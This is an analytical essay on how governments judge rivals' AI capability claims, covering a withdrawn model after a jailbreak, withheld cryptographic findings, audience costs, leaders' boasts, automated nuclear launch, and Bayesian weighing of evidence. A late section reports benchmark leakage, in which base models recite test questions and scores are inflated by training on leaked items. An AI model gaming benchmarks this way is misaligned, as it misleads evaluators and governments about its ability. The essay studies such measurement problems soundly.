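One official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Officials were in a good position to know, since a source told Axios that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the release, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026).

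The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that the models were exceptionally capable. According to a source close to Anthropic, the government had known of the planned release and hadn't objected, so it apparently acted because of the jailbreak. Anthropic said the method was simple and worked on other models too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, said the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over how the government could use its models, and officials may have had less patience with it than with a friendlier company. The controls ended when Anthropic promised better safeguards, not because the models had become weaker.

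A rival that wanted to know how well American models could hack would have learned more from the British and American tests published in July.

The episode also made it riskier for developers to warn about their models. One person described the outcome to Axios as a de facto licensing regime. A developer that exaggerates its model's danger for publicity now risks losing the model for weeks, which should discourage false warnings. Unfortunately, a developer that warns of a real danger runs the same risk.

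### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 2 December 2026 three American government bodies, including the NSA, said American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

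Outside the two companies, only the US government is known to have received the findings. Other cryptographers have nothing to test because the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out. The three US bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a notice it issued alone the same day, called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information.

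Other countries can still infer that the companies found something real. A company would be foolish to invent a mathematical weakness and report it to the NSA, which employs many cryptographers. The agreement between two competitors adds less evidence, since both gain if people think their unreleased models can break codes. The reassurance is weaker evidence than the admission. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), officials and the companies coordinated their statements after conflicting warnings had rattled markets. They would have wanted to calm people whether the threat was months or decades away.

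The proposed remedy suggests that the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods. The government and the companies want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which protects against future quantum computers and, according to the joint statement, rests on different mathematical principles. The new standards replace public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, which let strangers set up a secure connection and sign messages. They don't replace AES, the cipher that encrypts most data once a connection exists, so switching to them would not repair a flaw in AES.

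The companies' behaviour is some evidence of how seriously they take the findings. They now plan to switch their own systems to new encryption methods in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported the change on the day of the statement. Outsiders can check part of this promise, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption methods they offer. But many organisations already planned to switch, so doing it early is a less costly signal than it may seem.

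It is much harder to infer how serious the weaknesses are. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on a simplified version of AES and an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Neither affected any system in use. The word "weaknesses" could describe findings like these or findings close to a practical way of reading other people's messages, so the December findings could be either.

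Publishing the July attacks let outsiders check them, though some were easier to check than others. An attack like the one on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), so the finder can send the code to anyone who wants to see it recover keys. A method that speeds up a calculation but still leaves it too long to run is harder to check, because it needs a proof.

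The companies could in some cases show what they can do without revealing how. If the weakness were in RSA, an outsider could multiply two large secret primes, publish the result and ask for the primes. Checking the answer would take moments. This test works only if the method is fast enough to use, and a modest success would be ambiguous. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using known methods and about 2,700 years of processor time, while a common RSA key has 617 digits. A company that factored a 300-digit number might have a new method or might just have used an enormous number of computers.

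Such a demonstration would also reveal which algorithm is vulnerable, which the companies are trying to avoid. They have already helped rivals, since a foreign laboratory now knows there is something to find and can guess that it should start with public-key methods.

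## National leaders' statements and audience costs

A president who exaggerates a country's strength in AI rarely faces the lawsuits that a company would, so other governments need a different reason to believe what leaders say. The reason political scientists have studied most is the audience cost, which is the support a leader risks losing by backing down from a public threat. That risk may make the leader easier to believe.

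### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a public contest of endurance. At each moment, a leader can attack, back down or let the confrontation continue. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows the longer the confrontation lasts.

Suppose two kinds of state might claim an island. A determined state would gain 0.1 by fighting for it, and a half-hearted one would lose 0.2. Either would gain 0.5 by getting the island without a fight and nothing by dropping the claim quietly. If there were no penalty for backing down from a threat, both would make one. Now suppose a leader loses 0.15 by backing down after a public threat. This doesn't affect the determined state, which would fight if the rival resisted. The half-hearted state would back down and lose 0.15,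 so it makes the threat only if it thinks the rival is more than 23% likely to give in. A rival that hears the threat therefore has some reason to think the state is determined.

If the audience cost were above 0.2, even the half-hearted state would rather fight than back down once it had spoken. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, compare this to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken. The tactic can win the contest, but if two leaders both use it, they may end up in a war that neither wanted.

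Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships because their leaders face stronger domestic audiences. He also concluded that publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis has begun, since both sides took them into account before entering it. A leader who boasts during a crisis about strength the rival has already measured therefore gives the rival no new information.

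### What the experiments found

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for audience costs with survey experiments. In the main one, more than 1,100 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out from the start, and others that the president threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. The invaders won either way. About a third of the first group disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with about half of the second. Since the outcome was the same, the broken threat accounts for the difference of roughly 16 points.

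Leaders have some influence over their audience costs. Tomz found that these costs were higher once fighting had begun, but that a show of force beforehand made no difference. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2024) found that presidents could change the costs through their choice of words. Vague threats seem to reduce them. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) cites an experiment in which a fictional American president failed to stop a North Korean chemical attack and responded without nuclear weapons. The president lost approval after explicitly threatening a nuclear response, but not after only hinting at one. Snyder and Borghard describe research by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs fell substantially when the president could point to new information that made backing down sensible.

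In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), the political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe used survey experiments to study how Chinese citizens judge their government's handling of territorial disputes. People disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of vague threats that came to nothing, so a Chinese leader may gain support at home by talking tough without acting. A foreign government that hears such language should ask whether it commits Beijing to anything specific.

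These surveys use imaginary crises. Snyder and Borghard object that respondents are told about the broken threat directly, whereas news coverage might barely mention it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) avoids that problem by estimating audience costs from how states behaved in real disputes between 1993 and 2007. It finds that these costs tied leaders' hands in 78% of the country pairs studied. Its estimates depend on a model of why states escalate, so they will be wrong if leaders back down for reasons the model leaves out.

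### Leaders without voters

Democracies' expected advantage in making credible threats looks weaker once dictatorships are separated by type. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that, to make credible threats, a leader needs an audience that can punish, that dislikes empty threats and that foreigners can see. A small group of party bosses can meet these conditions as well as an electorate can. In October 1964, the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev after the plotters had secured the help of the KGB, the secret police, which he didn't control. Most of the plotters kept their jobs, so they had little to fear from his fall.

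Weeks tested the argument on international disputes from 1946 to 1999 by measuring how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. Targets that take a threat seriously should resist less often.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party state | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
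| Personal dictatorship | 48% |

Stable democracies had no advantage over single-party states, but the test is indirect. Snyder and Borghard report that a review of the databases used in several earlier studies found that in a large share of the disputes, nobody had made the kind of threat the theory is about.

Weeks's criteria for a personal dictatorship include whether the leader personally controls the security services and decides who gets high office. A single party has ruled China since 1949, but Xi Jinping removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has purged senior generals. The more his colleagues depend on him, the less they can punish him for an empty threat, and the less a foreign government should rely on audience costs when it judges his words.

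### Whether audience costs decide real crises

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out that audience costs are hard to observe in history. When these costs are high, leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so observers seldom see a leader punished for backing down. The number of observed cases therefore doesn't show how large the costs are.

Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can look at what happened next. They found hardly any sign of audience costs in crises since 1945. Leaders nearly always left themselves a way out, and no public that opposed military action punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The Reagan administration, for example, dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there after all. Where the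 public did demand firmness, it had usually wanted it before the leader made a threat. In 1898 British newspapers and ministers were already furious about the French presence at Fashoda, on the Nile, when the government published its uncompromising letters to France, so publication probably did little more to lock the government in.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in *Audience Costs* (2012), after examining about a dozen crises between great powers. Snyder and Borghard add that the mechanism works only if the threatened leader notices it. People tend to see a foreign government as more united than it is, so a dictator may never consider whether American voters would punish their president for backing down.

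The survey and historical evidence is compatible. Voters seem to dislike a broken promise to use force, but they care more about whether the policy was good, and careful leaders avoid promises precise enough to break. Audience costs are therefore probably real but modest. They are strongest when a leader makes a clear public threat, and statements about AI capability are seldom clear threats.

### A boast leaves nothing to carry out

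A leader can break a promise to respond to an attack, but saying "We lead the world in AI", like a company's claim about its model, doesn't commit the speaker to do anything. An audience will punish a leader for a false boast only if someone can show that it is false, and the audience trusts that person and still cares by then.

All of these have to happen, so the expected penalty is small. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody disproves a boast, a 50% chance that the audience then believes the correction, and a 40% chance that it still cares. The leader is then penalized 6% of the time. In the bargaining example, weak A gained 0.3 from a successful bluff, so a penalty imposed 6% of the time would have to be 5 to deter the bluff, which is five times the value of the prize.

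A claim to lead in AI is hard to disprove, mainly because a country can lead in chips or users while trailing in models or military software. Even for models alone, published estimates of the American lead over China in 2026 ranged from little more than a month to about eight months, depending on the model and the tests. Almost any claim that isn't absurd will fit some measure. A national leader whose country trails on every public test can still hint at a secret system.

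The audience also needs a source it trusts. *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* (Potter and Baum, 2010) argues that audience costs require a free press, because otherwise the public can't reliably learn how a foreign policy turned out. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev, 2006) models how citizens learn from opposition politicians, who want power, and from media that may be biased. In the United States, private organisations publish rankings of AI models and newspapers can report them freely. But the official tester, CAISI, is part of the president's administration, and voters may dismiss a correction from the other party. In China the state controls the news, and the leading American companies don't offer their models there, so few citizens can easily compare the two countries' products.

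A leader may suffer no damage even when the public believes a correction. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy repeatedly warned of a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. In February 1961, a few weeks after Kennedy took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there wasn't one. Kennedy's approval in Gallup polls stayed above 70% throughout that year. Voters had a free press and a correction from the government itself, but the truth was good news and the election was over. Kennedy may also have believed the claim when he made it, and voters forgive a mistake more easily than a lie.

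The audience has even less time to care about a false claim when it concerns AI. A test published in October can show that a leader's boast in July was false, but by then both countries will have newer models, and the leader can call the criticism out of date. The public may also respond to news that the lead is smaller than claimed by demanding more spending on AI, which could be what the leader wanted.

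### Khrushchev's missiles

Khrushchev's claims about missiles were far easier to test than a claim to lead in AI, because a camera can photograph a missile on a launch pad, but his claims still lasted about four years.

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. Anyone with a radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, and the two launches proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket powerful enough to cross an ocean. Khrushchev went further, saying in 1958 that the missiles were in mass production and telling the Supreme Soviet in January 1960 that the country could wipe any attacker off the face of the earth. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could compare missile production to making sausages when the country had only two or three missiles. Khrushchev replied that what mattered was for the Americans to believe it.

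American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down and the flights over the country ended. In August an American satellite called Corona returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the spy flights together. As more film arrived, American intelligence lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, from 50–100 in June 1961 to 10–25 in September. That October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

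The exposure made the bluff useless abroad, but it is difficult to find anyone at home who punished Khrushchev for it then. Soviet newspapers did not print American estimates, and some of the senior colleagues who could have punished him already knew roughly how few missiles there were. When the leadership removed him three years later, *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, included bragging among his faults, but the plotters also blamed him for poor harvests, constant reorganisation and the Cuban crisis. Weeks notes that *The Times* of London reported domestic criticism of his withdrawal from Cuba. That public retreat fits the theory of audience costs better than the exposed boast does.

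Khrushchev's boast did harm mainly by prompting the United States to build missiles much faster than he could. The more convincing the boast, the more it hurt his country. The prospect of such harm would not reliably deter a leader who expects to leave office before the rival catches up or who, like Khrushchev, hopes that fear will prevent an attack in the meantime.

The Americans needed to convince only themselves, not Soviet citizens. A government judging a rival's AI has no equivalent of the Corona spy satellites for models the rival keeps private.

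### Trump, Xi and Putin

US President Donald Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot". He claimed a large lead again in July, August, September and December, before and after his September summit with Xi. The gap changed during those months. In July, Kimi K3 brought Chinese developers closer to the frontier on most public measures, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed Kimi K3 down the rankings.

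A leader's claim is weak evidence if the leader would probably make it whether or not it were true. Suppose a president would claim a large AI lead over China 95% of the time if the lead were large and 90% of the time if it were small. The claim would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, so China should barely adjust its estimate. Silence would be stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of a small lead, because the president would stay silent 10% of the time if the lead were small and 5% if it were large.

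Trump had reasons to make the claim whether or not he believed it. A president about to negotiate with Xi gains from looking strong, as weak A did, and voters and investors like to hear that their country is winning. He also had a reason to say the opposite, since an administration that wants lighter regulation can argue that China is close behind. This second motive makes a claim of a comfortable lead only slightly more believable, because a politician can tell one audience that the lead is large and another that it is in danger.

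A president may also be sincerely mistaken. The most advanced American models belong to private companies, and Trump knows about their unreleased systems only what the companies and his officials have told him. He can't know from American sources alone what Chinese laboratories have in-house.

Xi has been more willing to mention weakness. At a Communist Party Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, he told officials to "recognise the gaps and redouble our efforts" and called for progress on advanced chips and basic software. State media published the remarks. In his New Year address that December, he praised China's competing AI models and breakthroughs in home-made chips.

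The two statements are consistent, since a country can make fast progress and still be behind. The April remark deserves more weight because it does nothing for China's prestige and supports Americans who say chip export controls work. But it was useful to Xi, who wanted officials to treat AI as urgent, and it gave no figure for the gap. It is good evidence that the Chinese leadership saw chips as a weakness in 2025, but weak evidence of how far China's best models trailed.

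The Chinese government had admitted the same weakness earlier, in its 2017 national AI plan, which listed basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips as areas where the country trailed. The plan also called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These targets are statements of ambition, so missing one does not prove that anybody lied. But the plan also tells thousands of officials where the country is weak, and that information has to be roughly right to be useful to them.

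Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, told students in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The remark showed that he thought AI was important, but he would have had the same reason to make it if Russia had no good models. His claims about weapons are easier to compare with later evidence. In March 2018 he announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, with almost unlimited range, and illustrated it with an animation. In October 2025 Russia said the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in a test, and Norway's intelligence service confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Outsiders could then confirm that Russia had something to launch, which the animation had not shown, but they still relied largely on Moscow for information about how it performed.

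### When a leader's words do inform

A leader's statement is most useful when a rival can check it. "We are far ahead" is too vague to check, but "Our armed forces will have 10,000 drones that can find targets without a radio link by next June" specifies a quantity, an ability and a date. The rival can watch factories and exercises, and if June passes without any sign of the drones, it also learns something about how far to trust the next such promise.

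Leaders' statements against their own interest deserve attention for the same reasons as any other admission. When Truman announced the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, he was telling Americans that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly. He had little to gain by inventing the news, and other countries could check for radioactive debris from the test. His announcement was therefore far better evidence of Soviet capability than a Soviet boast would have been.

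Budgets and laws can show whether a leader acts on a stated belief. In 2024 China set up the third phase of its state chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Spending on that scale supports the admission that chips were a weakness, though it doesn't show that the money solved the problem. A government has little reason to spend so much on a problem it doesn't have.

Policies, like words, can be ambiguous. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue. He might have done so because he believed the American lead was secure, because he wanted the money, or because he accepted Nvidia's argument that China would otherwise build a stronger chip industry of its own. A rival should give such a decision more weight than a speech because it has consequences, but the rival still has to work out which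 belief led to it.

### Letting a machine carry out the threat

AI could also change how credible a threat is. A leader who threatens nuclear war has to convince others that they would do something probably suicidal, and audience costs are small compared with that. A computer programmed to launch would not weigh the consequences.

The Soviet Union built part of such a system. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory once officers had switched it on. If it found them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, so a person still made the last decision. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, and a threat can't deter a rival that has never heard of it.

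Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether full automation would make threats more believable in three preregistered experiments. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin would make the final decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the attack.

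The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 British adults. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than those who read that Putin kept control. They also put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically clear.

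In October 2024 they put the question to 117 members of the British Parliament:

| Russian threat | MPs' average estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|
| Vague warning | 34.3% |
| Explicit nuclear threat, with Putin deciding | 38.5% |
| Explicit nuclear threat, with automatic launch | 39.1% |

Automation barely changed what the MPs believed, but their support for crossing the red line was about 9 points lower under the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or may have thought a retreat easier to explain to voters. The sample was small and each MP read both versions, so chance could partly explain why support fell when beliefs barely changed. The MPs' answers are still the best evidence here of how politicians would react, and they suggest a smaller gain in credibility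 than the public's answers do.

The experiments also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which removes the hardest part of judging such a threat. In a real crisis, the threatened government would have to judge a claim about software it can't inspect. Russia could demonstrate that a computer can launch a missile, but it couldn't easily prove that nobody has kept a way to stop it. A leader would want to keep an override in case of a false alarm, and would want the rival to think there wasn't one. The automated threat therefore ties a leader's hands only if the rival first believes a claim about capability.

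The short-term gain in credibility might still tempt a government to build the system. The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

### Promises of restraint

Leaders may also want to reassure rivals, and audience costs would have to do more to make their word believable here than they do in a crisis. If the United States seemed about to gain AI powerful enough to dominate other countries, its president could publicly promise never to use it to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest conclude that the fear of being caught breaking that promise probably wouldn't make it believable.

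American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain. Other states enforce promises by refusing to cooperate with those who break them, but a state with overwhelming power would need their cooperation much less. Patell and Guest also point out that the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds, so their sincerity now is a limited guide to later behaviour.

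Suppose domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive government and 1 to a restrained one, and either would lose 2 by breaking a promise not to dominate. The restrained government would keep its promise and the aggressive one would break it. Both would make the promise, since it carries no penalty until broken and may prevent an attack in the meantime, so the rival would learn nothing from it. The penalty would have to exceed 10 to bind the aggressive government, and a loss of approval or reputation is likely to be far smaller.

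Patell and Guest give audience costs some weight. They cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that such costs can make reassurances credible, and they think a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. For a more reliable guarantee, they suggest adding material penalties, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its promise. Those assets would still have to be worth more than domination.

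Boasting makes this problem worse. A president who tells voters that no one can close the country's lead in AI is also telling rivals that the country may soon be strong enough to ignore what they think of its promises. If they believe him about the lead, they have more reason to doubt anything he says about restraint.

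## Weighing several signals together

A government judging a rival's AI may have a president's boast, a developer's scores and its own test results, and these may conflict. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick described a method the agency had tried for combining such evidence. An analyst using it starts with the odds that a claim is true (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence.

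In the illustrative example below, a government begins by giving a 20% chance to the claim that a rival's AI matches its own frontier.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| The rival's leader boasts of parity | 1.1 | 0.28 | 22% |
| The developer reports a high score | 1.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| The model does well on held-out tests | 8 | 3.3 | 77% |

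The order of the evidence makes no difference. The held-out tests affect the estimate most. If the model had done badly on them, with a ratio of one fifth, the estimate would have dropped to about 8% despite the boast and the reported score. The result also depends on the starting estimate: with the same evidence, an analyst who began at 5% would end at 41%, and one who began at 50% would end at 93%.

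Critics of the method objected that analysts would never agree on exact ratios. Zlotnick replied that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but the disagreement is harder to see. He also thought the method made it easier to be fair, because the analyst judges only the new evidence and doesn't have to defend an earlier conclusion.

Evidence also loses value over time, because "the rival matches the frontier" means something different in October than it did in April. If newer models have reduced the likelihood ratio of the held-out tests from 8 to 3, the final estimate falls from 77% to 55%.

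### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something new. For five high scores with a ratio of 1.5 each, multiplying would raise the government's estimate from 20% to 66%. But if all five are high because the developer trained on leaked questions, together they are worth little more than one score, which would raise the estimate to 27%.

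*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found a case where leaks affected several tests at once. The researchers gave test questions to four base models, which have had little or no training beyond pretraining, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same tests, with answers, though none of these questions were in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 80% of GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85, the highest of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, its average fell to 69, the lowest.

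That penalty is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. The paper's figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 97% of the OpenBookQA questions and 86% of the GSM8K questions that it didn't recite, only slightly below its overall scores of 99% and 91%. It may have solved those questions or memorised them without reciting them, so the leaked tests are poor evidence for or against its ability.

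Benchmark leaks matter less if every model benefits equally. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out that all the scores then rise together and the ranking stays the same. ERNIE's advantage was not shared, since DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

Honest scores also overlap in what they measure. *One Capability or Many* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75%, based on 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Once one good test has measured that factor, a second adds little information.

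Zlotnick's example of a large country threatening a small neighbour shows how to handle such overlap. Troops moving to the border look like strong evidence of an invasion, but they add little after weeks of threats and military alerts. By then the only plausible alternative to invasion is extreme pressure that stops short of it, and a country applying that pressure would move troops too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Similarly, after one high score on a famous test, the main alternative to real ability is that the developer trained heavily for famous tests. A second such score is almost as likely under that explanation as under real ability, whereas success on a held-out test is much less likely.

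Testers can also alter familiar tasks to see whether a model can still solve them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of 89 programming tasks in their original form and 68% after changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell from 76% to 63%. The changes may have caused some of the drop by making the tasks harder, so its size doesn't measure how much the developers had overfitted.

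### Selected results and lower bounds

A receiver who ignores selection gives good results too much weight. Suppose a developer at the frontier passes a certain kind of test 60% of the time and a weaker one passes 20% of the time. Each pass then has a ratio of 3, and three passes have a combined ratio of 27, which would raise the government's estimate from 20% to 87%. But the developer may have taken ten tests and published only three passes. A frontier developer would have at least three passes to publish 99% of the time, and a weaker one 32% of the time, so the ratio is only about 3 and the estimate should rise only to 43%.

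The opposite mistake is to treat a lower bound on a rival's capability, such as a test of its best released model, as a measure of its full capability. This mistake does the most harm when the government knows about its own companies' unreleased models. If developers in both countries keep new models in-house for four months, comparing unreleased domestic models with the rival's released ones adds four months to the government's apparent lead.

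The American agencies handled a lower bound well in their September 1961 estimate, which the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. They had good coverage of just over half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put intercontinental missiles. They estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers. The low end allowed for only a few working launchers at known sites, and the high end allowed for sites they hadn't found.

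### What silence means

Silence can also be evidence, and its ratio depends on how often strong senders stay silent. If strong senders lose nothing by providing proof, most will provide it, as in the earlier example of the ten laboratories. If only 5% of strong senders stay silent and all weak ones do, silence has a ratio of 0.05 and lowers the government's estimate from 20% to about 1%. But if secrecy protects a military advantage, 70% of strong senders might stay silent. The ratio is then 0.7, and the estimate falls only to about 15%.

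A developer that publishes thirty scores but omits a well-known test could easily add the missing score, so the omission is some evidence of a poor result. A defence ministry that publishes nothing about its AI probably has the same policy for its successes and its failures, so its silence is weaker evidence of poor results.

When the receiver does the searching, finding nothing means more if the search was thorough. According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), American analysts in the late 1950s concluded that a lack of firm evidence of Soviet missile deployment did not mean that no missiles had been deployed. Their reasoning was sound because they could not watch most of the country. A search of half the possible locations will miss a single hidden site half the time, but it will miss all of ten randomly scattered sites only about once in a thousand searches.

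### American estimates of the missile gap

The receiver's expectations and interests can distort the evidence too. Khrushchev's boasts contributed to the American belief in a missile gap, but analysts in Washington also made errors. Until March 1957, they jointly estimated that the first Soviet intercontinental missiles would be operational in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff considers fairly accurate. After the Soviet missile test and the launch of Sputnik later that year, they moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and forecast more missiles. The table combines figures from Garthoff, the CIA's history and Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection on how the United States resolved the question.

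| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers expected by mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 |
| August 1960, Air Force | About 200 |
| Actual number | 4 |

The analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but very little about production or deployment, so their figures came largely from assumptions. According to a briefing note written for the CIA director in February 1961, they would have preferred to give no numbers but felt they had to because the missile was such a serious threat. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made more accurate estimates of these missiles, though they did poorly on medium-range ones.

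Worst-case planning was one source of error. Garthoff writes that analysts leaned towards the most threatening plausible estimate because they believed that underestimating the Soviet Union could bring disaster, while overestimating it would only mean too much insurance. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann adds that the early forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, which people compared with the number the United States planned to deploy. The Pentagon began to present a probable Soviet figure only in January 1960. A forecast of what a rival could train if it used all its chips on one model would likewise be easy to mistake for a forecast of what it will probably train. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* notes that working out a scenario in detail makes it easier to imagine and so seem more probable, which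 may be why people come to treat worst cases as forecasts.

The armed services had a financial interest in how large the threat appeared. Bird and Bird observe that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat, since it stood to gain money for bombers and missiles. Thielmann cautions that the Air Force's motives are hard to establish. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so their lower figures may also have been self-interested, although they were closer to the truth. An outsider could have treated each service as a biased sender and given most weight to any estimate that went against that service's interest. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's figures as a presidential candidate, and they helped his campaign.

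Expectations also affected how analysts read ambiguous evidence. Air Force intelligence took a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959 to mean that the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union was fixing problems. The second reading was correct, but the pause alone couldn't show that, because either situation would have led to one. When the other agencies lowered their estimate in September 1961, the Air Force still put the number at about 50. Zlotnick describes the same habit before the Cuban missile crisis, when an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba was likely to doubt refugees who said they had seen them.

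The agencies then made the opposite mistake. In 1964 they expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force had forecast no more than 900. Garthoff blames an assumption that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The agencies had lowered their exaggerated estimates of Soviet plans without getting better evidence of those plans.

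The missile gap is famous because the estimates were so wrong, so it is a poor guide to how often intelligence fails. The political scientist Alex Bollfrass reported in Good Authority that British and American estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War were right well over 90% of the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. The success rate may be less impressive if it includes many easy judgements about countries with little nuclear activity.

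One wrong estimate is also weak evidence that the analyst reasoned badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of victory at 70% and loses. The general may have been wrong or unlucky, and only a record of many such forecasts can show which. New AI models appear so often that a government could build such a record within a few years by writing down what it expects of each model before testing it.

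### The cost of each mistake

How much evidence a government needs depends on what it plans to do. It should act when the odds that the rival is level exceed the ratio of the loss from acting needlessly to the loss from failing to act when it should have. The figures below are again illustrative, and the last column gives the combined likelihood ratio a government would need if it initially put the probability at 20%.

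| Action | Cost of acting if the rival is behind | Cost of not acting if the rival is level | Act if the probability exceeds | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair critical software | 1 | 9 | 10% | None |
| Spend heavily to stay ahead | 5 | 5 | 50% | 4 |
| Attack the rival's data centres | 9 | 1 | 90% | 36 |

The evidence in the first example had a combined ratio of 13, which is enough to justify heavy spending but not an attack. The software repairs were worth doing even before any evidence arrived.

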